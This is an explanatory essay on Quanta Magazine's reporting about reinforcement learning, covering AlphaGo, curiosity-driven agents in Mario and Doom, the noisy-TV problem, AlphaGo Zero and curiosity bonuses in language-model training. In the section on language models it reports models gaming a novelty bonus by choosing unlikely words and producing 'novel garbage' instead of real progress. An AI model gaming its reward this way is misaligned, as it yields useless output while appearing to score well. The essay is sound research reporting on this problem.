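# Quanta Magazine's reporting on reinforcement learning, curiosity and game-playing AI

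## Reinforcement learning and Quanta's first article on it, 2016

Quanta Magazine is a free online magazine about mathematics, physics, theoretical computer science and basic biology. The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and the basic sciences, launched the magazine in 2012 and pays for it. According to the magazine's *About Quanta* page, the foundation has no say in the coverage, the staff choose the subjects, and nobody outside the newsroom reviews an article before publication. The magazine won the 2022 Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting. Partner publications reprint its articles, and some appear in translation in six languages.

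Quanta Magazine has covered reinforcement learning, the method by which software learns from rewards, since 2016. In March 2026 its *Reinforcement learning* tag listed 13 articles. Five appeared between March 2016 and November 2019: one on the Go program AlphaGo, one on "curious" machines, two on AlphaGo's successors and one on programs that play hide-and-seek. After a gap of more than two years, the other eight appeared between February 2022 and July 2024. They cover quantum computing, new mathematical proofs, virtual worlds, matrix multiplication, the pre-training of agents, the teaching of mathematics to computers, chess puzzles and, in the last article, machine learning in general. The tag is only a rough guide, since it omits Quanta's most direct treatment of reward functions, a 2020 article on the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

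### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, which may be a board game, a video game or a room with a robot in it. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the environment's current state. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The rule that determines this number is called the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

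A reinforcement learning agent has to produce its own examples by trying things, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. In supervised learning, which is more familiar, a program studies examples that people have already labelled with the right answers. Reinforcement learning has spread far beyond games. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an IBM interview with the Turing Award winner Andrew Barto, Brodsky credits it with the reasoning abilities of today's language models.

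Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to compare a small one now with a large one later. The usual way is to shrink each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The agent then maximises

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on.

Suppose an agent is at a fork in a small maze. If it turns left, it gets 2 points at once and the game ends. If it turns right, it gets nothing on the first two steps and 10 points on the third. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 2 and right is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent should turn right. With γ = 0.4, right is worth only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the agent should turn left. The maze and the rewards are the same in both cases, so choosing γ is part of choosing the agent's goal.

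Of course, the agent doesn't know these totals when it starts. It has to estimate them, and a common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate a little after every step:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the current state, *s*′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. The first trip to the right raises the value of the last square before the prize to 1. The second trip raises the value of the square before that one to 0.09. The right turn gains value only on the third trip, when it rises to 0.0081, whereas a single trip to the left raises the value of the left turn to 0.2.

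An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate will now go left forever and never find out that right is worth 8.1, so it has to explore. One simple rule is to follow the best estimate 90% of the time and act at random the other 10%. How much to explore is a central problem of the field, and it gets harder as rewards get rarer.

Chess and Go are an extreme case of delayed reward, because a player can make a hundred moves before getting a single result. Plaat's formulation gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end, with no discounting (γ = 1).

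### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. Specialists in computer games had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Two weeks later, Quanta published *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, a column by the computer scientist Michael Nielsen. It was the first article under Quanta's reinforcement learning tag and the last of the three columns on Nielsen's Quanta page.

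Nielsen wanted to know whether the techniques would matter outside Go. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its technology turned out to have little use outside chess.

Deep Blue had two main parts, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function gave any board position a score. Chess beginners learn a crude version, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five, and a queen nine. Deep Blue's version combined more than 8,000 factors, some of them subtle. For example, a pawn in front of its own rook normally lowers the rook's value, but Deep Blue lowered it less if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing something. In the search, the program looked at enormous numbers of move sequences, scored the positions at the end of them, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force against the opponent's best replies.

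The economist Mitsuru Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, gives the exact count as 8,150 parameters, which the IBM team adjusted by hand until the program played well enough. Igami adds that the team appears to have used statistics from 700,000 human games for a back-up library of openings, which Nielsen doesn't mention. So Deep Blue did learn something from data, but its judgement of positions came from people.

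The recipe failed in Go because nobody could write the evaluation function. Many articles at the time attributed the difficulty to the number of possible positions, roughly 10¹⁷¹ compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess. Nielsen accepts that the number matters but argues that it doesn't explain why Go should be harder for computers than for people. Strong Go players talk about a position having "good shape", and decades of work had not produced a formula for such judgments. From 2006, programmers partly avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Those programs reached strong amateur level but then stopped improving.

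DeepMind first trained a neural network, the policy network, to predict the move a good human player would make in a given position. It then used reinforcement learning by self-play, in which the network played against earlier versions of itself and was adjusted to win more often. DeepMind next used a large set of self-play games to train AlphaGo to estimate how likely a position was to end in a win. During a real game, AlphaGo combined these with tree search. The policy network narrowed the choice of moves, and the learned estimate replaced the kind of hand-built score Deep Blue had used.

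### Nielsen's account against DeepMind's

DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016. Two of the developers, Silver and Hassabis (2016), published a summary, *AlphaGo*, the same week. Nielsen's outline matches theirs at each stage but differs in details, including the number of human games.

Nielsen puts the number of games at 150,000. A year and a half later, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) put it at 100,000. Igami and Plaat both give 160,000, as does a survey, *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), which adds that the players ranked from 6 to 9 dan on the online Go server KGS. Silver and Hassabis instead give the number of moves, 30 million. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so that is roughly 150,000 games. Nielsen's figure is therefore a fair approximation. The 100,000 figure would require games to average 300 moves,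 so it looks like a mistake or very loose rounding.

Nielsen also puts the policy network, after both training stages, at the level of a human amateur, which is defensible but understates its strength. The survey rates the network at about amateur 3 dan after the first stage alone, and the self-play version beat that earlier version in 80% of games. The self-play version also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work. It did so by choosing moves directly from the board position, without searching ahead as Pachi did. This was probably the best evidence available for a column about intuition, and Nielsen didn't use it.

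Nielsen warns that the valuation of positions was "slightly more complex" than he describes. AlphaGo had a separate value network, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions from self-play, each labeled with the game's eventual winner. During play, the program combined this network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games, which it generated using a third network that was faster but weaker.

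Later accounts contradict each other on which version of the policy network guided AlphaGo's search. Nielsen writes that the search favoured moves that were likely according to "the policy network", but doesn't specify the version. Igami and Plaat say it was the version improved by self-play, while according to the survey it was the version trained only on human games. If the survey is right, AlphaGo's candidate moves were based on patterns in human play even against Lee Sedol, and its training to win affected its play only through the value network.

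### The argument from intuition

Nielsen argues that AlphaGo is important because its method of learning from examples might extend to the many other human skills that depend on judgements people make well but can't explain. Computers have always been able to search for the best value of a function that somebody has written down, as Deep Blue did on a large scale. AlphaGo's developers had no such function, so they had a network learn one from examples, and the learned function serves the same purpose as a strong player's feel for the board.

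As support, Nielsen cites an earlier DeepMind network that learned 49 Atari video games, often outscoring human experts, and a 2015 program that redraws a photograph in the style of a painter. Figures on search also support his argument. Silver and Hassabis say Deep Blue examined thousands of times more positions against Kasparov than AlphaGo did in its games, so AlphaGo must have gained much more from each position.

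The claim is somewhat too broad, because programs had learned to evaluate positions before AlphaGo. In 2005 the chemist Kunihito Hoki wrote Bonanza, a program for shogi (Japanese chess), and fitted its evaluation function, with 50 million parameters, to 50,000 professional games. It won the computer shogi championship the next year. But Hoki still had to choose which features the function should consider, mainly the relative positions of groups of three pieces. Nobody had a workable list of features for Go, and AlphaGo's deep networks had to find most of the useful patterns themselves. I think Nielsen's point holds in that narrower form.

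The search also contributed a great deal. Plaat reports that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, loses about 2,000 Elo points when it plays from its network alone. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess and Go players, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger side should score about ten times as much as the weaker, so a gap of 2,000 means about 100,000 times as much. Whatever the network has in place of intuition, it doesn't beat champions without search. Nielsen credits the combination of learning and search, but the column puts much more emphasis on learning.

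Nielsen cautioned against concluding that computers are close to general intelligence because they can now do intuition as well as logic. The word "intuition" covers many different abilities, and success at some doesn't guarantee success at the rest. Neural networks also fail in strange ways. In 2014 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a good image-recognition network misclassify it. Plaat cites later evidence of a related weakness in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in simulated contests between robots.

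Nielsen's remaining worry was that AlphaGo needed so many examples, since a person learns Go from far fewer than 150,000 games. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, but it still relied on a large number of games, playing 4.9 million against itself in three days.

Later systems give some support to the broader prediction. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) credits AlphaGo's approach with a long line of successors, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 and the theorem prover AlphaProof. Deep Blue has no comparable list. Hassabis runs DeepMind, so he has reason to be generous in tracing AlphaGo's influence, but AlphaProof does use the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaZero, another successor of AlphaGo. Nielsen had suggested in 2016 that such networks might one day help with mathematical proof.

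In the column, Nielsen mentions the network's goal only in passing, as its "chance of winning", before moving on to patterns. But the two training stages had different goals. In the first, DeepMind scored the network on matching the human's move, even when that move was a blunder. In the second, it scored the network only on the result of the game. Silver and Hassabis say they made the change because they wanted to beat the best players, and imitation wouldn't be enough to do that.

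The second objective also does not depend on the margin of victory. A win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty, so AlphaGo had no reason to risk a safe lead for a bigger one, as it might have had if rewarded for territory. In a record of its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, Plaat notes that in the second game AlphaGo rejected one move in favor of a safer one that still won, as a program with that reward should.

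The rules of Go determine who has won, so DeepMind didn't have to invent this reward. The Atari games also came with a score. Nielsen ends by wondering whether networks could learn the judgement that goes into proofs, stories and good explanations. A computer can check a formal proof and reward a correct one. Before it could reward a story or an explanation, somebody would have to decide what counts as a good one.

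## Curiosity as a reward: the September 2017 article and the research behind it

In September 2017, Quanta Magazine published *Clever Machines Learn How to Be Curious*, an article by John Pavlus about an agent that, unlike AlphaGo, computes its own reward. Deepak Pathak, Pulkit Agrawal, Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell built the agent at the University of California, Berkeley. It learned to play part of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game.

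Pavlus starts from Agrawal's complaint that "in the real world, there are no points." A robot searching a damaged building gets no score for each room it checks. Someone could write a reward function for that robot, but would have to redo much of the work for the next job.

Even when a reward exists, it may come too rarely to help, which is the problem of sparse rewards. Suppose an agent gets a point only after one exact sequence of ten moves, and it picks each move at random from four options. It will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Until then, all rewards and value estimates stay at zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Rein Houthooft of OpenAI told Pavlus that an agent in this position "just goes haywire".

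The Berkeley group's remedy was a curiosity reward, which the agent earns when it wrongly predicts what will happen next. The reward shrinks as its predictions improve, so the agent has to look elsewhere for more. Pathak and Agrawal drew on the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Laura Schulz, who had shown that babies and toddlers prefer to play with the objects that surprise them most. Pavlus extends the comparison to the game, where pressing "down" does nothing to Mario, so the agent soon predicts the result perfectly and stops earning a reward for it. Pressing "up" has varied results, and moving right nearly always reveals something new. The agent therefore hops to the right, which also happens to be the way through the level.

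The comparison with infants explains the idea well but overstates the agent's curiosity. Agrawal describes children as running experiments to learn what they don't know, whereas the agent is rewarded for any prediction error, even one that learning could never remove.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, call their reward generator the intrinsic curiosity module. It predicts a short list of numbers, called features, that summarises the next frame, rather than the frame's pixels. To explain why they avoided pixels, they give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will go, so the error in predicting pixels would stay high and the agent would keep watching.

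A neural network called the inverse model learns which features to use. It gets two successive states of the game and has to guess which action the agent took between them. Leaves give no clue to the action, so the network has no reason to represent them. A second network, the forward model, gets the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The curiosity reward is

*r* = (η/2) ‖*φ̂* − *φ*‖²

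where *φ̂* is the predicted list of features, *φ* is the actual one, and η (eta) is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

With only two features (the real module used 288), the forward model might predict (0.2, 0.9) when the next frame gives (0.6, 0.6). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After more practice, the model predicts (0.55, 0.62) for the same move, and the squared error falls to 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0029. The reward for that move is now about one eighty-sixth of what it was, so the agent does better to try something else.

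The two models also depend on each other. If the features only had to be predictable, the network could set them all to zero and always predict them correctly. Because it also has to guess the action, it must keep some information about the frame.

Pavlus describes the filtered features as including only things that can affect the agent or that the agent can influence, but he leaves out the inverse model, which learns these features by guessing which action the agent took. Readers therefore can't tell how the software identifies those things, or see a weakness in the method. An enemy walking towards Mario can kill him, but it may give no clue to which button the agent pressed. Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover such dangers, but the guessing task doesn't guarantee that they will. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up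 that Pathak co-wrote, acknowledges that the features may miss important things the agent can't immediately affect.

### The experiments in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms within 2,100 steps. It got +1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise. The group made the task harder by changing where the agent started:

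- In the "dense" setting it started at random in one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. The curious agent learned much faster than an ordinary one that explored by occasional random moves.
- In the "sparse" setting it always started about 270 steps from the vest, even by the best route. The ordinary agent failed. The curious agent succeeded, and so did a version that predicted pixels.
- In the "very sparse" setting the distance was about 350 steps. The ordinary agent and the pixel version never found the vest, while the full module got a perfect score in 66% of runs.

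The last figure, 66%, presumably means two runs out of three, since the group ran each method only three times.

They also replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in the sparse setting. The full module still reached a perfect score, while the pixel version, which had managed the task without noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that the features filter out irrelevant flicker. But the noise always filled the same part of the view, so the agent couldn't seek it out or switch it on. The experiment therefore tested whether noise would swamp the curiosity reward, but not whether it could draw an agent away from its task.

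In Mario, curiosity was the agent's only reward. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it in parts of the level it could already predict. It crossed "more than 30%" of the first level before a pit 38% of the way through stopped it. Jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Pavlus puts the agent's progress at "about halfway" and quotes Agrawal blaming a gap that needs 15 or 16 actions in order. That must be the same pit, so the article's figure is too high and should have been a little over a third.

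Once the agent could predict its own death at the pit, it earned almost no curiosity reward for going back. The same thing happened when Pathak and colleagues moved an agent trained on Level 1 to Level 3. It covered an average distance of 319 with no further training, but only 97.5 after more training there on curiosity alone. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, its reward had run out, and its policy slowly got worse. The group compares this to boredom.

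With more training, Mario got past the pit. Burda and colleagues used a more stable learning algorithm, trained far longer and ran 2,048 copies of the game at once, and their agent discovered 11 levels on curiosity alone. They tested 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features from an inverse model, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, but the agent never received the score as a reward. Curiosity favours good play in Breakout, for example, because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent already knows. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because game designers make progress lead to new sights. If so, success in games is weaker evidence that curiosity would work in places that nobody designed to be explored.

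Pavlus reported two doubts about whether this was curiosity. The neuroscientist Paul Schrater thought the model had more to do with motor control than with "the intuitive concept of curiosity", but also called it the most intelligent short-term way to get an agent to learn a new environment. The Mario results fit the motor-control view, since the agent mostly learned to run, jump and avoid being killed. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who had built computational models of curiosity for over a decade, argued that curiosity needs a body, or something like one, to limit what the agent can do. Without such limits, the agent meets surprises everywhere and its behaviour ends up looking random. This objection had little force for Mario, who had only 14 possible actions, but it has more for language models.

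### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new and unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Pavlus calls it the "novelty trap" and writes that the Berkeley agent "neatly sidesteps" it because of the features it uses.

Less than a year later, Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the end. An agent with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time, while an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. The group then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with the inverse model's features and with others, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

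The inverse model failed here because it worked as designed: to infer from two frames that the agent has changed the channel, a network has to use information from the screen. The agent now controls the television, so the features include it, but the next picture is still unpredictable. Pavlus's claim holds for leaves and clouds but not for a television with a remote control. Darrell's comment in the article that there was "no guarantee" the system would always pick out what was relevant was more accurate.

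Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a formula that shows where the trouble comes from. For a predictor that makes the best possible use of what it has seen,

expected surprise = information gained about the environment + unavoidable randomness

For example, once the agent knows a coin is fair, another flip teaches it nothing, so the first term is zero. But each flip still carries one bit of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning reward forever by flipping the coin.

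In October 2018, Burda and some of the same colleagues proposed a way round the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). A network with fixed random weights turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list instead of predicting the future. The second network's error is high for unfamiliar frames and low for familiar ones. Each frame has only one correct list, so a random event such as a coin flip doesn't make the target unpredictable.

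The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The new agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no curiosity reward. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next frame's features scored only 400. It got stuck on random events, as a curious agent can in front of a noisy television. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through, and it went back and forth between two rooms.

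This was the first method to beat the human average on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It still had trouble with long plans. To finish the first level, the agent had to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier for an immediate reward, and it rarely did. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) later found that an older bonus based on estimated visit counts matched the newer ones on this game. However, that comparison used only the curiosity reward from random network distillation, without other parts of the method that had mattered to its score.

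Another approach is to reward learning progress, the fall in error, instead of the error itself. The drop from 0.25 to 0.0029 in the example above would earn a reward, but static would earn nothing because its error never falls. Pathak and colleagues rejected this idea in 2017 because nobody had a practical way to measure progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure it with a second network that estimates how wrong the predictor was before its latest update. They report more exploration in a noisy maze and higher Atari scores than earlier methods. They still call exploration around noisy televisions "an open problem", and say that random network distillation, among other methods, needs huge amounts of data before it filters out noise reliably.

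### Prior knowledge as the other answer

Quanta returned to sparse rewards in February 2023 with *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics*, which describes a different solution, in which agents learn from text and video before they start trial and error. Victor Zhong of the University of Washington and colleagues tested this in five game-like settings. The hardest was NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, where the agent first watched recordings of ordinary human players. It then learned many times faster than an agent starting from nothing and reached a level that the other never did, though the advantage was slight in the simpler settings. In Minecraft, Anima Anandkumar's team used captioned videos to build MineDojo, which can reward an agent for a task that somebody describes in words, so people no longer have to write a separate reward function for each of thousands of tasks.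 Unlike curiosity, which gives an agent a reason to keep exploring, prior knowledge reduces how much it has to explore. But this approach depends on having recordings, and Zhong pointed out that no database of that sort could quickly teach robots to move intelligently.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Language models combine the two answers. They start with extensive prior knowledge from text, and since 2025 several groups have added curiosity rewards to the later stages of training. In a common form of that training, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the correct ones. The reward is sparse because even a long solution is scored only once, at the end. The model also tends to settle too early on a few ways of answering.

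Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it finds surprising itself. Their bonus is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ

where *T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to each one. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. If every token had a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30.

With this bonus, a model with about 4 billion parameters averaged 50.6% on four sets of maths problems, up from 48.2%. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard American school competition, its score rose from 20.8% to 23.3%. The share of these problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as one would expect if the bonus made the attempts more varied. The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. In ordinary training, its confidence gradually became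 as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

These gains are modest, and they depended on later reducing the bonus. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2%, the same as without any bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it sharply.

They also capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because a model can raise *B* by choosing unlikely words, without finding a new idea. A correct proof in strange phrasing gets a higher bonus than the same proof in plain phrasing, and nonsense may get a higher one still. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize *CDE* and a method based on the Berkeley module for this, saying that both confuse surprising wording with useful exploration. Oudeyer's warning applies here because a language model can choose from its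 whole vocabulary at every step, far more than the 14 actions available in Mario.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, saw the failure in their own training runs. When they applied random network distillation to the model's internal activity and let wrong answers earn the bonus, the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". The usual precaution is to give the bonus only to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) does this to avoid encouraging "diverse failures", and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum ordinary reward. But Yang and colleagues describe another method that rewards novelty only in wrong answers, presumably to push the model away from an approach that isn't working. They found no study that compares such methods on the same benchmark, so it isn't clear which is better.

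Restricting the bonus to correct answers doesn't remove all the harm. When Punjwani and Goldblum added such a bonus directly to standard training, the model's answers became more varied, but its maths got slightly worse and it did worse on tests of general knowledge. The checker marks only maths, so it can't detect damage to anything else the model knows. To avoid these problems, they trained two copies of the model. One explores with the bonus. The other never receives the bonus and learns from at most 500 of the explorer's solutions per round, after a filter has removed wrong, overlong and repetitive ones. After one round, the second copy did better than a model given standard training for four times as many steps.

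*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same prediction error for the opposite purpose, to keep a language model away from unfamiliar answers, where a high score is more likely to be a scoring mistake.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling the bonus in *CDE* curiosity. One of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for prediction errors in 1991. They argue that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, whereas the bonus measures only the model's surprise at its own output. The objection is strong for maths problems, because when a model adds a word to a solution, the next state is just the old text plus that word, so the environment has no response to predict.

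An agent that runs experiments or computer commands can be wrong about what the results will be. Amayuelas and colleagues point to WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about how its environment works and revises them as it acts. Its developers tried prediction error and learning progress as the reward, and prediction error worked better because progress was hard to estimate.

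## Learning by self-play: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their limits, 2017 to 2023

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 began by imitating human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. Quanta Magazine covered the result under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own".

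### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero replaces AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single network, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For any position, the network outputs *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Its weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

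Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, and at every step it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that the move has led to so far. *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has visited it. Early on, *U* steers the search towards moves with a high probability. *U* shrinks with every visit to the move, so *Q* gradually matters more, and the search spends most of its time on moves that turn out well. Each move's share of the visits becomes a new probability, π.

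Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, so without search the program would play A. The search also starts with A, but a few moves deeper it finds a strong reply for the opponent. *Q* for A drops, and the search visits B more often. If A ends up with 400 visits and B with 1,200, the search probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, which now favor B.

After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

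*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's weights θ small, which helps to prevent overfitting, and the constant *c* sets its strength.

In the example, suppose *v* was 0.2 and the player won. The first term is 0.8² = 0.64 and the second is 0.99, for a total of 1.63 without the third. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* to 0.5, the total falls to 0.86. The next search starts with a higher probability for B, so it can use its simulations to make finer distinctions and produce a better target.

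Searches do change the preferred move in real games. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reproduces a chess position analysed by AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. AlphaZero's network gave a probability of 29.8% to a move to d3 and 10.2% to the best move, to d5. After just 64 simulations, the program estimated the chance of winning at 60.1% for d3 and 87.1% for d5.

Quanta Magazine explains this loop well, but it mistakenly presents learning from the game's result as new, along with learning from the search. Only using the search as a training target was new, because the original AlphaGo's value network had already learned from the results of self-play games.

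### "Learns to learn" and the "primary limit"

In machine learning, "learning to learn" usually means that a system improves how it learns, so that it picks up the next task faster. AlphaGo Zero did not do this, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the loss function and the search procedure, and self-play changed neither. As the program played better, the games it learned from also improved. The headline is wrong on this point, though the article describes ordinary learning.

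The article claims more broadly that doing without human knowledge "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". Silver and Hassabis (2017) similarly wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The evidence for this in Go was good. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

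The 100–0 score is weaker evidence, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In Silver and colleagues' tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, was rated about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee. Much of that gap may therefore have come from the network changes rather than from training without human games.

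AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used nearly the same algorithm and network as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human data. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. So human games held the program back somewhat, but it still far surpassed the people who had played them. AlphaGo Zero learned without those games, but it still relied on two things that most problems lack, exact rules for simulating any line of play and an undisputed winner at the end.

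### Would it work outside games?

Joshua Sokol took up that objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). By then, AlphaZero had used almost the same method to beat the best specialised programs in chess, shogi and Go. Besides the difficulty of stating a goal, Sokol gives two reasons why this success might not extend beyond games. Chess and Go players see the whole board, whereas a negotiator or a doctor has to act on partial information. Self-play also needs a realistic environment to play in. The roboticist Chelsea Finn pointed out that all the results so far came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".

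Hidden information proved to be the smaller obstacle. Sokol's article reports that the poker program Libratus, which learned by self-play, had beaten four professionals in January 2017. AI had not yet mastered the video game StarCraft II, because players see only the parts of the map where they have units or buildings, and a game can run to thousands of moves. By October 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But AlphaStar had first learned to imitate recorded human games, a step that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. DeepMind then trained it in a league of agents, including some whose only task was to find weaknesses in the others.

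The need for a simulator has been a more lasting limit. DeepMind's MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of how a game works and planned with that instead of the written rules. This partly answers Yoshua Bengio, who had told Sokol that a learned model of a complex reality is very different from a perfect one. But MuZero still trained in the actual games, where millions of mistakes did no harm. A robot arm learning to screw on a bottle cap can't train that way unless somebody builds an accurate simulation of touch.

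Protein folding was DeepMind's favourite example of a use beyond games. Sokol suggested that a program might treat it as a game and try to beat its own best score, as human players had done since 2008 in the online game Foldit. AlphaFold did solve the problem of predicting protein structures, but by supervised learning. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and on the sequences of related proteins. It also learned from some of its own confident predictions, but it had no opponent and no score to beat.

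Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, expected self-play "and other ways of consuming a very large amount of computing power" to become more important. He also thought dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. Reinforcement learning became a standard part of training language models, but mostly without self-play. The reward for chatbots usually comes from a model of what human raters prefer, while the reward for mathematics and programming comes from checking the answer or running the code.

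DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, shows how far the second kind can go. DeepSeek gave a language model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but the model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, and its attempts were compared only with its other attempts at the same problem. By 2026 developers were using similar training for long tasks with tools, such as writing software. Such training takes a lot of computing power, as Sutskever said, because the model must write many long attempts for every problem.

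### Mathematics

Mathematics has exact rules, unlike Sokol's other examples. Quanta Magazine published two articles in 2022 on game-style agents in mathematics. The first, in March, covered Adam Zsolt Wagner's program, which builds a graph one connection at a time and gets a higher reward the closer the graph comes to disproving a conjecture. The program disproved several conjectures this way, but it resembled AlphaGo only loosely because it had no opponent and no tree search. The second, in November, covered AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero. Each move in AlphaTensor's game uses one multiplication and loses a point, so a high score means a way to multiply matrices with few multiplications. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. Mathematicians soon improved on its result for 5×5 matrices.

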